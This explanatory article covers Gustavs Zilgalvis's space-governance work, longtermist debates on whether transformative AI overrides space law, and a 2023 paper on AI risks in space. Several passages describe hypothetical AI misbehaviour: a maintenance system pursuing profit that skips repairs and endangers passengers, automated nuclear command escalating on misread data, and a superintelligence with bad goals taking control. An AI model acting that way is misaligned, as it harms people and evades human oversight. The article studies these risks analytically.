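# Gustavs Zilgalvis on space governance, longtermism and AI

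## Zilgalvis and the founding of the Center for Space Governance in 2022

Gustavs Zilgalvis is a researcher in space and AI policy. In 2022 he and Bartu Kaleagasi founded the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit research organisation. Space governance means the laws, treaties, standards and norms that regulate what states and companies do in outer space. Diplomats and lawyers have worked on it since the first satellites, but the Center grew out of a newer interest among people who think early choices about space could determine how a very large number of people live much later. Zilgalvis co-wrote a paper on AI in space in 2023 and then moved towards AI policy.

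### What space law settles and leaves open

Space law rests on the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967. Under Article I, every state may explore and use space, and should do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Under Article II, no state may appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Under Article IV, states may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, or build military bases or test weapons on celestial bodies. Under Article VI, each state is internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space, which it must authorise and continually supervise.

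The drafters did not define "national appropriation", and lawyers still disagree about whether a company that digs ice out of the lunar surface owns the ice, given that no government can own the ground. A 2015 United States law recognizes such ownership for US citizens, but that is only one country's interpretation. The ban on orbital weapons covers only weapons of mass destruction, so it does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired from the ground at satellites. The treaty has no specific rules on clearing debris or directing traffic in orbit. Each state keeps jurisdiction over the craft it registers and the people aboard, but the treaty contains very little else on how a permanent settlement should govern itself or how land should be allocated.

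Governments have not filled these gaps with new treaties. In *The Big Bang of Space Governance*, Tepper (2022) counts five space treaties between 1967 and 1979 and none since, and expects no more in the foreseeable future. Tepper sees rule-making moving gradually towards a "polycentric" model, in which many separate bodies each supply some of the rules. Richard DalBello, a member of the advisory committee of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, has since reached a similar conclusion. He finds that the leading spacefaring nations do not treat space governance as a core diplomatic priority, and that near-term progress will probably come from coalitions of like-minded states, technical standards written by industry, and smaller agreements. Martinez and Johnson argue in *Is space a Global Common?* (2026) that even the old idea of space as a commons belonging to all humanity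 is losing acceptance internationally.

A research group that entered the field in 2022 therefore had many gaps in space law to study, but not much reason to expect that governments would soon turn a good proposal into a treaty.

### The movement the Center addressed

Zilgalvis and Kaleagasi announced the Center to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. The movement's main public discussion site is the EA Forum, a community blog. It opened in 2014 with the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the site's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry.

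Many readers of the Forum are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. If humanity lasts and spreads, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, so slightly improving future people's prospects could outweigh a large improvement now. Space matters to longtermists because most of the room and energy is beyond Earth. Longtermists also worry about lock-in, a state in which early decisions or values become very hard to reverse. If the first rules for settling space were locked in, the few people who wrote them would have influence far out of proportion to their number.

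Plenty of other problems also have high stakes, so effective altruists compare them by three tests. Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how far work can help, and neglectedness is how few people are already doing that work. The tests are more than a checklist. In their usual quantitative form they are three factors of a single product:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

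The middle terms cancel, leaving the good that one more person can expect to do. The last factor is why this movement is drawn to small fields. One newcomer to a field of ten researchers raises the effort by 10 per cent, while one newcomer to a field of ten thousand raises it by 0.01 per cent, so if the two problems are equally important and tractable, the first newcomer does a thousand times as much good. But because the factors are multiplied, the product is zero if nobody can shift the problem, however few people work on it.

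Space governance looks important and neglected, but its tractability looks doubtful. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, assesses how much a person could achieve by working on a given problem. According to the EA Forum's *Space governance* entry, it rated space governance a "potential highest priority area", meaning that a closer look might place it among the top global problems. However, 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* profile describes deliberations led by powerful countries and companies that mostly follow their existing interests, which outsiders will usually find hard to influence.

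### The two founders

Zilgalvis took a first-class degree in theoretical physics at University College London and published research in computational high-energy physics, according to his biography at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where he later enrolled for a master's degree in international policy. He came to policy through AI, an interest that predated the Center. He held a summer research fellowship in AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where several of the ideas behind longtermism took shape before it closed in 2024.

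Kaleagasi studied law at University College London, took a master's in international affairs at Columbia, and has worked on innovation analysis at the European Space Agency and in venture capital at Seraphim Space, according to the Foresight Institute's *Bartu Kaleagasi* page. He also co-founded an AI start-up.

The dates when the two began are less certain than the dates when they went public. The Org's *Gustavs Zilgalvis*, a page in an online directory of company staff, lists 2020 for the Oxford fellowship and January 2022 for the start of the directorship. If the second date is right, Zilgalvis was already at work a month before 80,000 Hours published its profile in February 2022, so the profile cannot have first given the founders the idea. But such a directory is weak evidence, and the January date may be accurate only to the year.

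### The announcement of 10 July 2022

The launch post on the EA Forum takes about a minute to read. Both founders signed it, an account named Space Governance posted it, and bibliographies list it as Center for Space Governance (2022), so no sentence in it can be attributed to Zilgalvis alone.

Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis describe the Center's scope as "current, emerging, and future issues in space policy", which rules nothing out. Their main aim is to "define and map the field of space governance". Space law had had treaties, a United Nations committee and specialist lawyers for decades by 2022, so this aim would be odd if it applied to the whole subject. It makes more sense if they meant the long-term side, where hardly anyone was working, and they do later write of "setting the foundations for this emerging field". They do not explain where the new field would stop and ordinary space law begin.

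Besides mapping the field, the founders promise to advance "effective solutions" to the greatest challenges and opportunities of humanity's future in space. A group can map a field without persuading anybody, but a solution to a space policy problem needs a government or a company to adopt it. The founders name no particular challenge or solution in the post, so readers can't tell how they meant to divide their time between research and persuasion.

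Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis planned to develop the Center's research agenda "in the coming months", with a focus on the long-term implications of space governance. They intended to build on Fin Moorhouse's recent 80,000 Hours profile on why the problem might matter. They also thanked Moorhouse for bringing together "the first EA space community" that year, and said that several of its members had joined their team.

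In the rest of the post, the founders sought research fellows and research affiliates for the summer, from August to October, and welcomed applicants of any background and level of experience. They also invited supporters and advisers to get in touch. August was three weeks away and the agenda would take months, so the first fellows would have arrived while the founders were still deciding what the Center should study.

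Almost everything in the launch post is assertion or plan. Its only support for importance is a phrase about great challenges, for neglectedness the word "emerging", and for tractability the hope that effective solutions exist. The post refers to the 80,000 Hours profile, which contains the actual argument. This is normal for a launch notice, but it limits what readers can conclude about Zilgalvis. He was willing to co-sign a plan that took the profile as its starting point, but the post doesn't show whether he accepted every claim in the profile or which claims mattered most to him.

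### Replies on the Forum

The EA Forum listing shows 73 points and six comments for the post, a friendly reception for the topic. Moorhouse's Forum version of the profile, posted two months earlier, has 65 points in the same listing. Points come from readers' votes, and a vote for a launch notice may mean only that the reader was glad someone was trying.

One commenter, whom Kaleagasi addresses as Caleb, called the plan exciting and asked who was on the core team, explaining that this was the main thing to look for in the announcement of a very young organisation. The question was reasonable, since the Center had no agenda or publications yet and outsiders had little except the people to judge it by. Kaleagasi replied that he and Zilgalvis were leading the Center, that they were "in the process of bringing on board our first team members", and that the website would list everyone once this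 was final. According to the post, however, several members of Moorhouse's community "have joined our team". Probably those people had agreed to take part and the founders had not yet settled their roles. In July 2022, only the two founders had been named publicly.

Kaleagasi has one other comment on his Forum profile. In it he agrees with somebody "about the tractability of space governance over time", repeats that the Center is laying foundations for the field, and asks for supporters. The profile doesn't show the remark he was answering, and his wording could mean either that the work gets easier as space activity grows and governments feel the need for rules, or that it gets harder as countries and companies acquire interests to defend. He gives no reasons. The view is Kaleagasi's, and nothing connects it to Zilgalvis.

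### The Center after the launch

The Space Futures Initiative, a group with similar aims, appeared within about two months. Led by Madeleine Chang, Carson Ezell and Olaf Willner, it set out in September 2022 to research the long-term future in space and run student discussion groups at Harvard and MIT. Its directors named the Center among the organisations they hoped to work with. In *Space governance is not a cause area*, Jordan Stone (2025) treats the founding of both groups as part of a period when the subject was "briefly trendy" among effective altruists.

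In its only project on public record, the Center agreed to cooperate on a Latvian space law with Latvia's Ministry of Economics, its Ministry of Education and Science, and the innovation laboratory of its State Chancellery. According to an undated notice from Latvia Space, *The Center for Space Governance to Develop a Study*, the Center was to write an extensive report with case studies of space law in selected countries and recommendations for Latvia. The ministries hoped to support investment and the growth of the national space industry, and to offer a model for the Baltic region and the rest of the European Union.

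This work is far removed from settling other planets, but it connects with the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to authorise and supervise their companies in space. States usually do this through a national law, and a country without one has to improvise when its first satellite firm asks for permission. The job also suited a small group better than treaty reform would have, because a government had asked for the advice. It served the long-term focus of the announcement only if national space laws of the 2020s still have any influence once people live beyond Earth, which the notice does not discuss.

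Searches turn up no research agenda, list of fellows or finished report from the Center, and no published version of the Latvian study. Some of these may exist, since the EA Forum's *Center for Space Governance* page refers to an official website. Searches also turn up no Forum post or comment under Zilgalvis's own name. This isn't evidence that he disagreed with the announcement or the replies to it, because Kaleagasi was answering for both founders. Zilgalvis's known public work on space governance consists of the co-signed announcement, the co-written 2023 paper, and a talk on the governance of Mars, which the Foresight Institute's *Gustavs Zilgalvis* page lists under a 2024 conference.

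## The argument the Center built on, and the objection about AI

Tobias Baumann made a longtermist case for space governance on the EA Forum in January 2020, two and a half years before the Center's launch. His post, *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected*, is the oldest the EA Forum lists under the topic. Baumann worried that without common rules, powers spreading through space would race to claim resources and could fight wars far larger than any on Earth. His main reason for starting early was distance. The nearest star is 4.3 light years away, so a message sent at the speed of light would take 8.6 years to get a reply, too long for any court on Earth to police a settlement there. Settlers would have to take the means of enforcement with them, so the powers involved would need to agree on rules before anyone left. Baumann admitted he did not yet have a good sense of how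 feasible this was.

80,000 Hours added "governance of outer space" to a list of further problems on the recommendation of a Forum commenter called Tobias, who was probably Baumann. In February 2022 it published a full problem profile by Fin Moorhouse, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for Space Governance said it was building on this profile. Moorhouse thanks Baumann and Bartu Kaleagasi, among others, for conversations that guided him, but notes that their help doesn't imply full agreement. So one of the Center's two founders had some influence on the argument it adopted. Moorhouse doesn't thank Zilgalvis.

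### Moorhouse's case

Moorhouse argues that almost everyone who ever lives might live somewhere other than Earth. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars can support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer, and he knows of no insurmountable obstacle to spreading among them. He thinks those lives could go badly. In space, attackers could have an advantage over defenders, whoever grabs territory fastest could be rewarded, and people under a cruel regime might have nowhere to flee. He expects governance to account for much of the difference between good and bad outcomes, as it does on Earth.

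That makes space governance urgent only if rules written in the next few decades affect how people govern space much later. Moorhouse describes two ways this could happen. Settlement could be gradual, taking a century or more, and an early founding document could continue to govern the settlements as they grow, as the US Constitution did while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold.

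Settlement could also be sudden. People may one day build small, very fast probes that carry instructions for making settlements and copies of themselves from the matter and energy they find. One burst of launches could then settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and the senders might find it hard to reverse their decisions. Biological humans wouldn't travel, though the probes might carry digital minds. Moorhouse quotes Holden Karnofsky, then head of a foundation that funded both 80,000 Hours and Moorhouse's own institute. Karnofsky thinks that whoever runs such an expansion might be able to make the settlements' values "stable for many billions of years".

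Moorhouse next argues that the law has fallen behind what companies and states are doing. The cost of launching a kilogram fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. He counted nearly 4,000 working satellites in low-Earth orbit in the Forum version of May 2022, and the current 80,000 Hours profile lists more than 10,000 by mid-2025. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have followed the United States in writing national laws on space resources. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led framework for exploration, and China and Russia have announced a rival one.

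He takes this as a sign that early work could have unusual influence, before companies and governments have too many interests to defend. Events since 2022 give that hope little support. The Forum version gives several major agreements some chance of adoption within a decade. The current version drops that estimate, describes a UN working group on space resources as slow moving, and attributes the lack of limits on weapons against satellites to geopolitical divisions. Gaps in the law may give newcomers an opening, but they may also exist because powerful states prefer them.

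The argument for arms control is separate and much more immediate, and someone who cares nothing about the distant future could accept it in full. Militaries use reconnaissance satellites to spot missile launches and nuclear explosions. A country that loses them in a crisis can't tell whether it is under attack, and it may strike because it fears the worst. Moorhouse illustrates the danger with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine. The submarine was too deep to receive radio, and its captain took the explosions as a sign that war might have begun. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla commander, who happened to be on board, overruled him. India, China, the United States and Russia are now developing weapons that could blind each other in a similar way, and Moorhouse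 suggests agreements not to target reconnaissance satellites.

It is also the less neglected part. Moorhouse estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but that fewer than five study it from a longtermist perspective, together doing perhaps one full-time job's worth of work. One newcomer would double the long-term effort but add only about 0.2 per cent to the whole field. The case for leaving another career to join therefore rests mostly on the long-term work, where the chance of achieving anything is hardest to judge.

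### The work he proposed and his own doubts

Moorhouse's proposals range from the orbits in use today to other stars. The most near-term one deals with debris. According to his profile, some 130 million pieces are in orbit, each moving about ten times faster than a bullet. An operator who leaves junk behind bears only a small part of the harm, like a factory that dumps chemicals in a river, so he wants rules that give operators a reason to clean up. He also wants an international authority to direct traffic in orbit, and sees no major obstacle to one, since everybody gains from fewer collisions.

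Moorhouse thinks states should decide who may own which resources before the race for them begins. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a cautionary example. It declared lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind", and no major spacefaring nation ratified it because the phrase suggested that whoever did the mining would have to share all the rewards. Moorhouse prefers clear rules for distributing exceptionally large windfalls, which would leave companies a reason to go. Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer who commented on the Forum version, suggested that companies bid for a licence to an asteroid or an orbit near the Sun, then pay a continuing tax based on the winning bid. Regulators could raise or lower the tax to control how fast people use up the solar system's resources.

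Moorhouse's arms control agenda includes technologies with peaceful uses. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it, so he suggests that countries monitor such machines together. He doesn't consider this an urgent threat, because the risk from asteroids this century is very low and anyone who wants to cause mass destruction has cheaper weapons.

His last area is premature lock-in. Nobody knows yet what kind of future in space would be best, so he would like humanity to take time to reflect before doing anything irreversible, and to require that uncrewed craft be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because he wants early rules to last long enough to shape settlement, and rules that last that long are themselves a form of lock-in. He concedes that people who push for a framework now may lock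 in a worse one than their successors would have written. This objection applies less to research and to rules meant to keep options open, such as the one about answering messages.

Moorhouse also suspects that political forces may decide the outcome of UN talks whatever any one delegate does. His counterexample is Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who proposed in 1958 that the world eradicate smallpox and lived to see it done by 1977. But every country wanted to be rid of smallpox, whereas a limit on space weapons requires the countries that are ahead to give something up. Some advocates of space settlement want to escape government altogether. Moorhouse answers that voluntary coalitions also count as governance, as does work to prevent overbearing rules.

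### Whether early rules would last

Moorhouse's long-term case is weakest where it relies on rules surviving until large-scale settlement begins. The danger, which he calls washout, is that later decisions override early work and leave no trace of it. In a footnote to the profile, he weakens his own constitutional example by noting that constitutions don't tend to last nearly as long as the American one. He advises readers to start off very sceptical that a space constitution written today would survive long enough to matter.

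A rule's chance of surviving depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 2 per cent chance of abandoning a given rule in any year. The chance that it is still in force after T years is then 0.98^T, or 36 per cent after 50 years, 13 per cent after 100 and less than 2 per cent after 200.

The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost sixty years, but for most of that time nobody could have profited from breaking its ban on national appropriation. Once mining began to look possible, several countries wrote their own interpretations. A commenter under Baumann's post cited American history, in which settlers and governments often kept their treaties with native peoples until they wanted the land or resources badly enough, then found excuses to break them. The commenter acknowledged that the laws of war have held up better, since states at least claim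 to respect them and sometimes punish violators. Another commenter pointed out that the first colonies would have to obey Earth because they would depend on it for supplies, as the International Space Station does. Later colonies might not depend on Earth, and rules that worked in the early period could stop working.

Moorhouse suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on very distant questions, such as who may claim territory beyond the solar system. A government that expects no benefit for centuries gives up little by being generous, and can use its vote to signal goodwill. That may well make an agreement easier to sign, but the signatories will have given up almost nothing, and their successors will have no particular reason to keep it when the territory becomes valuable.

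A rule can still matter after its repeal if the people who replace it start from its text or from the habits it created. *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, a research group with which Moorhouse has since published, builds on the more general claim that some actions have predictable, path-dependent effects on the long-run future. Applying this claim to space law requires a reason to think that negotiators will look back at the old rule rather than start again. That is easier to believe if settlement comes gradually than if the world has just been through an upheaval.

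### The exchange about AI

One reader of the Forum version thought Moorhouse had badly underplayed transformative AI, which he discussed last but which the reader considered the most likely upheaval. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The reader thought a superintelligent AI could well become a singleton, a single agent or body with effective control over the world at the highest level. An AI with bad goals might wipe out humanity, and the rules for space with it, while one with good goals would very quickly surpass all earlier human reasoning about space. In both cases, the reader argued, present work on long-term space governance would be irrelevant.

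The reader also described futures in which the work might matter. In one, several national AIs fail to cooperate, and norms developed in advance might slightly reduce the damage. In another, humanity holds off building superintelligence for centuries. In a third, superintelligence is so hard to build that disputes over space have time to undermine cooperation on other dangers, including AI. The reader thought such futures unlikely and wanted Moorhouse to examine how likely they were.

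Another commenter, whom the reader calls Charles, objected that this reasoning would count against every project not directly about AI. The reader partly agreed, but saw a difference in when the benefits arrive. Suppose self-sustaining settlements on Mars would take 80 years without superintelligence, and superintelligence comes in 60. By then a health programme would have given people decades of life, whatever happens afterwards, while plans for governing the settlements would have helped no one.

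Moorhouse agreed in his reply that space is likely to matter greatly this century only if transformative AI arrives, because wide and rapid settlement would need it. On balance, he was "significantly less excited" about long-term space governance than about AI governance and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He noted that the objection did not apply to arms control, and the reader accepted this.

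He thought the crux was how much early precedent and research would carry over once transformative AI arrives, assuming people have solved alignment. His answer was "probably not a ton". But he thought that anyone confident that nothing carries over should be just as sceptical of other efforts to improve governance or values before AI arrives, and he was not that sceptical. For example, people might become convinced beforehand that they should not rush to settle space. He put the chance that this conviction would make a difference at a little above zero.

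In a reply, the reader divided the work into two parts. The first is research, on questions ranging from engineering to whether settling a given solar system would be good at all, and an aligned superintelligence could soon do this better than any researcher today. The second is getting people to want to act morally rather than selfishly. The reader granted that this might need preparation, for instance so that AI developers care about other humans and possibly animals.

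This concession has implications the reader doesn't draw. Much of space governance is about dividing things between parties who already know what they want, and better advice from AI doesn't settle their disputes. The outcome then depends on whom the AI obeys. If one government or company controls it, that party can decide how to use space, and the best way to influence the decision is to work on who controls AI. If several powers have strong AI, they will need terms that all of them can accept, and a rule they already know is an obvious place to start. The value of early space law therefore depends largely on how likely a singleton is, which neither side tried to estimate.

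AI also changes the arithmetic of washout in a way that partly helps Moorhouse. Take the same 2 per cent yearly risk, and let s be the chance that a rule survives the arrival of transformative AI:

- without transformative AI, with settlement in 150 years: 0.98^150 ≈ 5 per cent
- with transformative AI, with settlement in 20 years: 0.98^20 × s ≈ 67 per cent × s

On these invented numbers, a rule written today is more likely to last until the age of settlement in the AI case if s is above about 7 per cent. A rule that survives may still make no difference, because an AI or its controllers might have chosen the same rule anyway. Even so, the objection holds only if s is very small, and it is much stronger against a treaty clause about Mars in 2170 than against a norm that leading powers hold when the first probes become possible.

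The reader's example put superintelligence 60 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as possible by 2030. On that timescale, there would be only a short wait before a rule mattered, but also only a few years to get anyone to adopt it.

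### American policy as a shorter route

Jackson Wagner, who worked at a start-up developing a commercial version of GPS, was surprised that Moorhouse put so much weight on the United Nations and so little on the US government. He argued that US rules could be as influential as UN agreements even in the long-term future, that they are more detailed and forceful than broad treaties, and that American effective altruists have a better chance of changing them. The 19 countries that had then signed the Artemis Accords accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021, or 89 per cent. The Accords provide for "safety zones" around landing sites, which many people see as a first step towards claiming territory.

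Wagner listed the agencies that make the decisions. The Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite constellations and is the main regulator working on debris, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and NASA sets goals that smaller space agencies often follow. It would be hard to talk SpaceX out of going to Mars, but the company might listen to advice on how to govern a settlement there. Wagner would keep universal treaties for dangers that a single defector could cause, such as an attack on satellites or the launch of a self-replicating probe. Even on weapons, Wagner would often begin with a deal between two powers.

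Another commenter, who worked at the charity Founders Pledge, also doubted formal arms control in space. Verification is difficult because a craft built to remove debris can also remove an enemy's satellite. The commenter expected more from norms, industry standards and measures to build confidence between rivals.

Their approach makes the work more tractable but its results somewhat less durable. A future administration can rewrite an agency rule far more easily than many governments can renegotiate a treaty. The approach works best if the first settlers bring American rules with them and later arrivals adopt those rules. Moorhouse also thinks small countries can play a role, and cites Luxembourg, whose government intended its law on space resources as a precedent for the rest of the world. The Center's later work on a Latvian space law could have had a similar use.

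### Ezell's reply for the Space Futures Initiative

The Space Futures Initiative faced the same objection when it launched in September 2022. A commenter addressed as Chris was excited but doubted that there was "any plausible model" on which space governance becomes truly important before AGI. Carson Ezell, one of the group's directors, agreed that specific regulations made before AGI might well not be very important, especially in the worst cases, and said that only part of the group's research would concern such regulations.

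Ezell gave several reasons to continue. The values of the leading space actors could become very important, and some parts of a space governance framework might remain after AGI. The group therefore wanted mechanisms that could be scaled up later to coordinate those actors. Space could also serve as a trial for governing AI, because both are in some sense unprecedented and may require reform of existing institutions. Regulators could try adaptive governance in space, for example, revising the rules as they learn, and see how it performs before applying it to AI. Most of the research, however, would explore what space might look like after AGI.

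The trial would have to produce results before AI regulators needed them. There has been no major space treaty since 1979 and AGI may be a few years away, so international law is too slow, though national licensing might be fast enough. Ezell's point about values has held up better. Jordan Stone observes in *JordanStone's Quick takes* that the biggest space company is now also an AI company, so anyone who influences its leaders may affect both fields.

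### How 80,000 Hours rates the problem now

In 2022, 80,000 Hours used the label "potential highest priority area", which no longer appears on the profile. The label on the stored page from May 2026 is "Sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours explains there that the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact openings than on its top problems. The change may not be a demotion, because the old label described how the problem might rank after more study and the new one describes how often 80,000 Hours would advise a reader to take it up. 80,000 Hours could have used both at the same time.

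In March 2026, 80,000 Hours placed space governance high on its main list, in a group of newer issues between engineered pandemics and great power war, ahead of factory farming, global health and climate change. The site's menu also lists it among six "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control to AI.

Not everyone accepts that order. In a comment on Stone's *Space governance is not a cause area*, a reader who expected to help award research grants in the field could not see how an extra person there would do more good than one in global health. The commenter argued that everyone in the space sector already knows anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, and that the sector lacks coordination and enforcement. Another reader replied that even if space governance is not the best single choice, giving it a small share of the movement's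 effort could still do enormous good in some futures.

AI seems to be part of the reason for the high position. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to a world with AGI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI's transformative effects. When it updated its list that June, it refocused its emerging priorities on speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. It doesn't explain how it applied this to space, but the likely link is Moorhouse's sudden scenario, in which advanced AI makes settlement happen sooner. In the profile, Moorhouse still gives the arrival of transformative AI as a reason to consider working on AI instead.

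## The 2023 paper on the risks of AI in space

*Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, Zilgalvis's only known paper on space governance, appeared in *Frontiers in Space Technologies* in June 2023, eleven months after the Center's launch. It deals with more ordinary AI than the superintelligence that worried Moorhouse's reader. Catherine Richards, Tom Cernev and Asaf Tzachor of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote it with Zilgalvis and Kaleagasi. The five describe how space programmes use AI, what could go wrong, and which rules might reduce the danger.

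The paper is a perspective article, in which researchers set out their view of a field. The authors ran no experiment, and they use examples to illustrate how systems might fail without estimating how often they would. Richards and Cernev are the corresponding authors. According to the contribution statement, all five authors made a substantial intellectual contribution, but it doesn't specify who wrote what, so no passage can be attributed to Zilgalvis alone. The authors also take a definition from "Zilgalvis, 2014", an article on regulation and innovation in Europe. That author's initial is P. in the reference list, and nothing connects the article to Gustavs.

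### Where AI works in space

Richards and colleagues sort space activity into three "economies". The Earth-for-space economy consists of telescopes, launch pads and other ground equipment for observing or reaching space. Here AI helps to find planets. Astronomers record a star's brightness over time, and a regular dip suggests that a planet is passing in front of it. Machine-learning models trained on large collections of these records can spot planets better than people can.

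The space-for-Earth economy uses equipment in orbit, such as communications satellites, to improve life on the ground. Those satellites share space with about 36,500 pieces of debris wider than 10 centimetres, and engineers have developed algorithms that help a satellite plan its own manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

The space-for-space economy covers activity in orbit and beyond that helps people live there without depending on Earth. Most of it doesn't exist yet, but the Curiosity rover on Mars already navigates by itself and chooses which rocks to analyse.

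AI has such a large role in space because of the distances and dangers involved. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a boulder in real time. The paper predicts that a mature space-for-space economy will rely mainly on autonomous vehicles and "artificial astronauts", meaning humanoid robots or cybernetically enhanced humans. Progress since then has been more modest. According to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), Stanford researchers first brought machine learning to robots on the International Space Station in 2025, and the robots planned their movements 50 to 60 per cent faster.

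The paper groups the benefits of AI by the three economies, but groups the dangers into technical failure, gaps in governance, and moral questions. Readers therefore don't learn which economy is most exposed to which danger. The paper matches each class of risk with two of the six principles in NASA's 2021 Framework for the Ethical Use of AI.

### A maintenance system that ignores wear

The clearest example of a technical failure involves predictive maintenance software, which forecasts when parts will need attention. If a space tourism company programmed it to maximise profit through low costs and many launches, the software might disregard wear on the equipment, and passengers could die. Richards and colleagues compare this with the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the Space Shuttle broke apart after rubber seals in a booster failed.

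They give no figures, but invented ones show the mechanism. Say that replacing a worn seal costs $1 million, including delayed launches, and that flying with it adds one percentage point to the chance of losing an $80 million spacecraft. The system compares the cost of the repair with the expected loss:

- counting only the spacecraft: 0.01 × $80 million = $0.8 million, so it skips the repair
- counting six passengers at $10 million each as well: 0.01 × $140 million = $1.4 million, so it orders the repair

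The arithmetic is correct both times. In the first case the company gave the system the wrong goal, which is the alignment problem on a small scale. A better goal might still not be enough, because somebody has to estimate the added risk. Few spacecraft have flown with a worn seal, and a model trained on such a short record might put the added risk at 0.2 percentage points. The expected loss would then be $0.28 million, and the system would skip the repair even though it had fully counted the passengers' lives.

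The shortage of data is a recurring concern in this part of the paper. Developers can train a self-driving car on plenty of data from driving on Earth, but nobody has recorded the conditions a craft will meet when landing on a new planet. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that the powerful chips needed for sophisticated AI did not yet tolerate radiation well enough to work reliably beyond the atmosphere.

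The comparison with Challenger has a weakness. Human managers approved that launch although engineers had warned them about the seals in cold weather, so pressure to launch can cause this mistake without any AI. Automation could make the mistake more likely by removing the engineers who object.

The paper's remedies are mostly good engineering practice. Neutral third parties would check data for errors and bias, experts would scrutinise the algorithms, and operators would log each system's decisions so that investigators could learn from near misses. This is probably the most achievable part of the paper, since a government can require all of it from a company that wants a launch licence.

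### Nuclear command and the gaps in governance

The second class of risk arises because AI and space technology are both developing faster than the law. For example, the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state pay for damage its space objects cause on Earth whether or not it was at fault, but for damage in space only if it was at fault. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that fault is hard to establish when an AI system fails to avoid a collision, because the operator, the developer and the state that licensed the launch may share the blame. The 2023 paper had called for new rules on liability and on who owns AI systems in space.

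The paper's gravest example is nuclear command, control and communication, the network a nuclear-armed state uses to detect attacks and send orders to its forces. Much of it depends on satellites. New military technologies leave leaders less time to decide, which makes it more tempting to let software make some decisions. If the software misclassifies an event, it could start an unintended escalation.

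If a solar storm disabled an early-warning satellite, officers with an hour to spare could check the space weather and telephone the other side. An automated system with data on very few such failures might instead treat the loss as the start of an attack and put forces on alert, and the rival's system might then respond to the alert. Moorhouse also fears what a state might do when it loses its satellites. According to the paper, automation could also leave no time for anyone to step in the way the flotilla commander did on the Soviet submarine in 1962.

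The opposite mistake is also possible. In a scenario by Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, a military AI system malfunctions and generates false satellite positions. A unit trusts them and moves an important satellite, which cuts a link to an early-warning system and delays the detection of a real missile launch. The AI only supplied information and people decided to move the satellite, but having a human in charge is little protection if everything that person knows about the situation comes from the faulty system.

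Both cases are hypothetical. Richards and colleagues describe an incentive to automate, and don't report that any state has handed nuclear decisions to software.

### Moral questions

On moral questions, the authors would give priority to AI projects that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or reduce global catastrophic risks, and would put self-sufficiency in space ahead of artificial astronauts. They want retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. They also suggest that if AI becomes sentient, people will have to consider whether it is right to expose it to the harshness of space or fit it with a kill switch.

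Their suggestion for lethal systems is weak. They think Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics may help define how much human oversight such systems need. But the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so it would ban autonomous weapons outright and offers no guidance on supervising them. Asimov also built many of his stories around ways the laws go wrong.

In one passage, the authors warn that AI may help lay the foundations of human settlements and carry harmful biases into them, a concern close to the longtermist worry about lock-in. They want the AI's training data to represent all of humanity. They don't discuss how long such biases would last or how many people would live with them.

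### Human oversight and its limits

Richards and colleagues distinguish four levels of oversight by how much people intervene:

- human-in-command: high intervention
- human-in-the-loop: medium intervention
- human-on-the-loop: low intervention
- human-out-of-the-loop: none

In common usage, a person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can override. The authors propose supervising a new system closely at first, then less closely as it proves consistent, predictable and reliable. They would tighten supervision again if the system met unfamiliar choices or had to weigh the mission against people's safety.

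The paper proposes that systems whose mistakes could kill, such as life support or weapons, never become fully autonomous. Fixed "ethical limits" would always keep human intervention at a medium or high level. The paper suggests building on the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording sets no minimum, so a commander with seconds to respond could decide that very little judgment is appropriate. A fixed limit would therefore have to be stricter than the directive.

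The paper's own limit conflicts with its ideas for long missions. It describes AI assistants that would keep crews alive during cryogenic sleep. Under the limit, a person would have to supervise those assistants closely, but the crew would be asleep and radio signals could take many minutes to reach Earth. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) faces the same difficulty in its policy brief *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025). It recommends a human in the loop where signal delays are short, and a human on the loop, with robust safeguards, in deep space. Having a human on the loop counts as only low intervention on the 2023 paper's scale.

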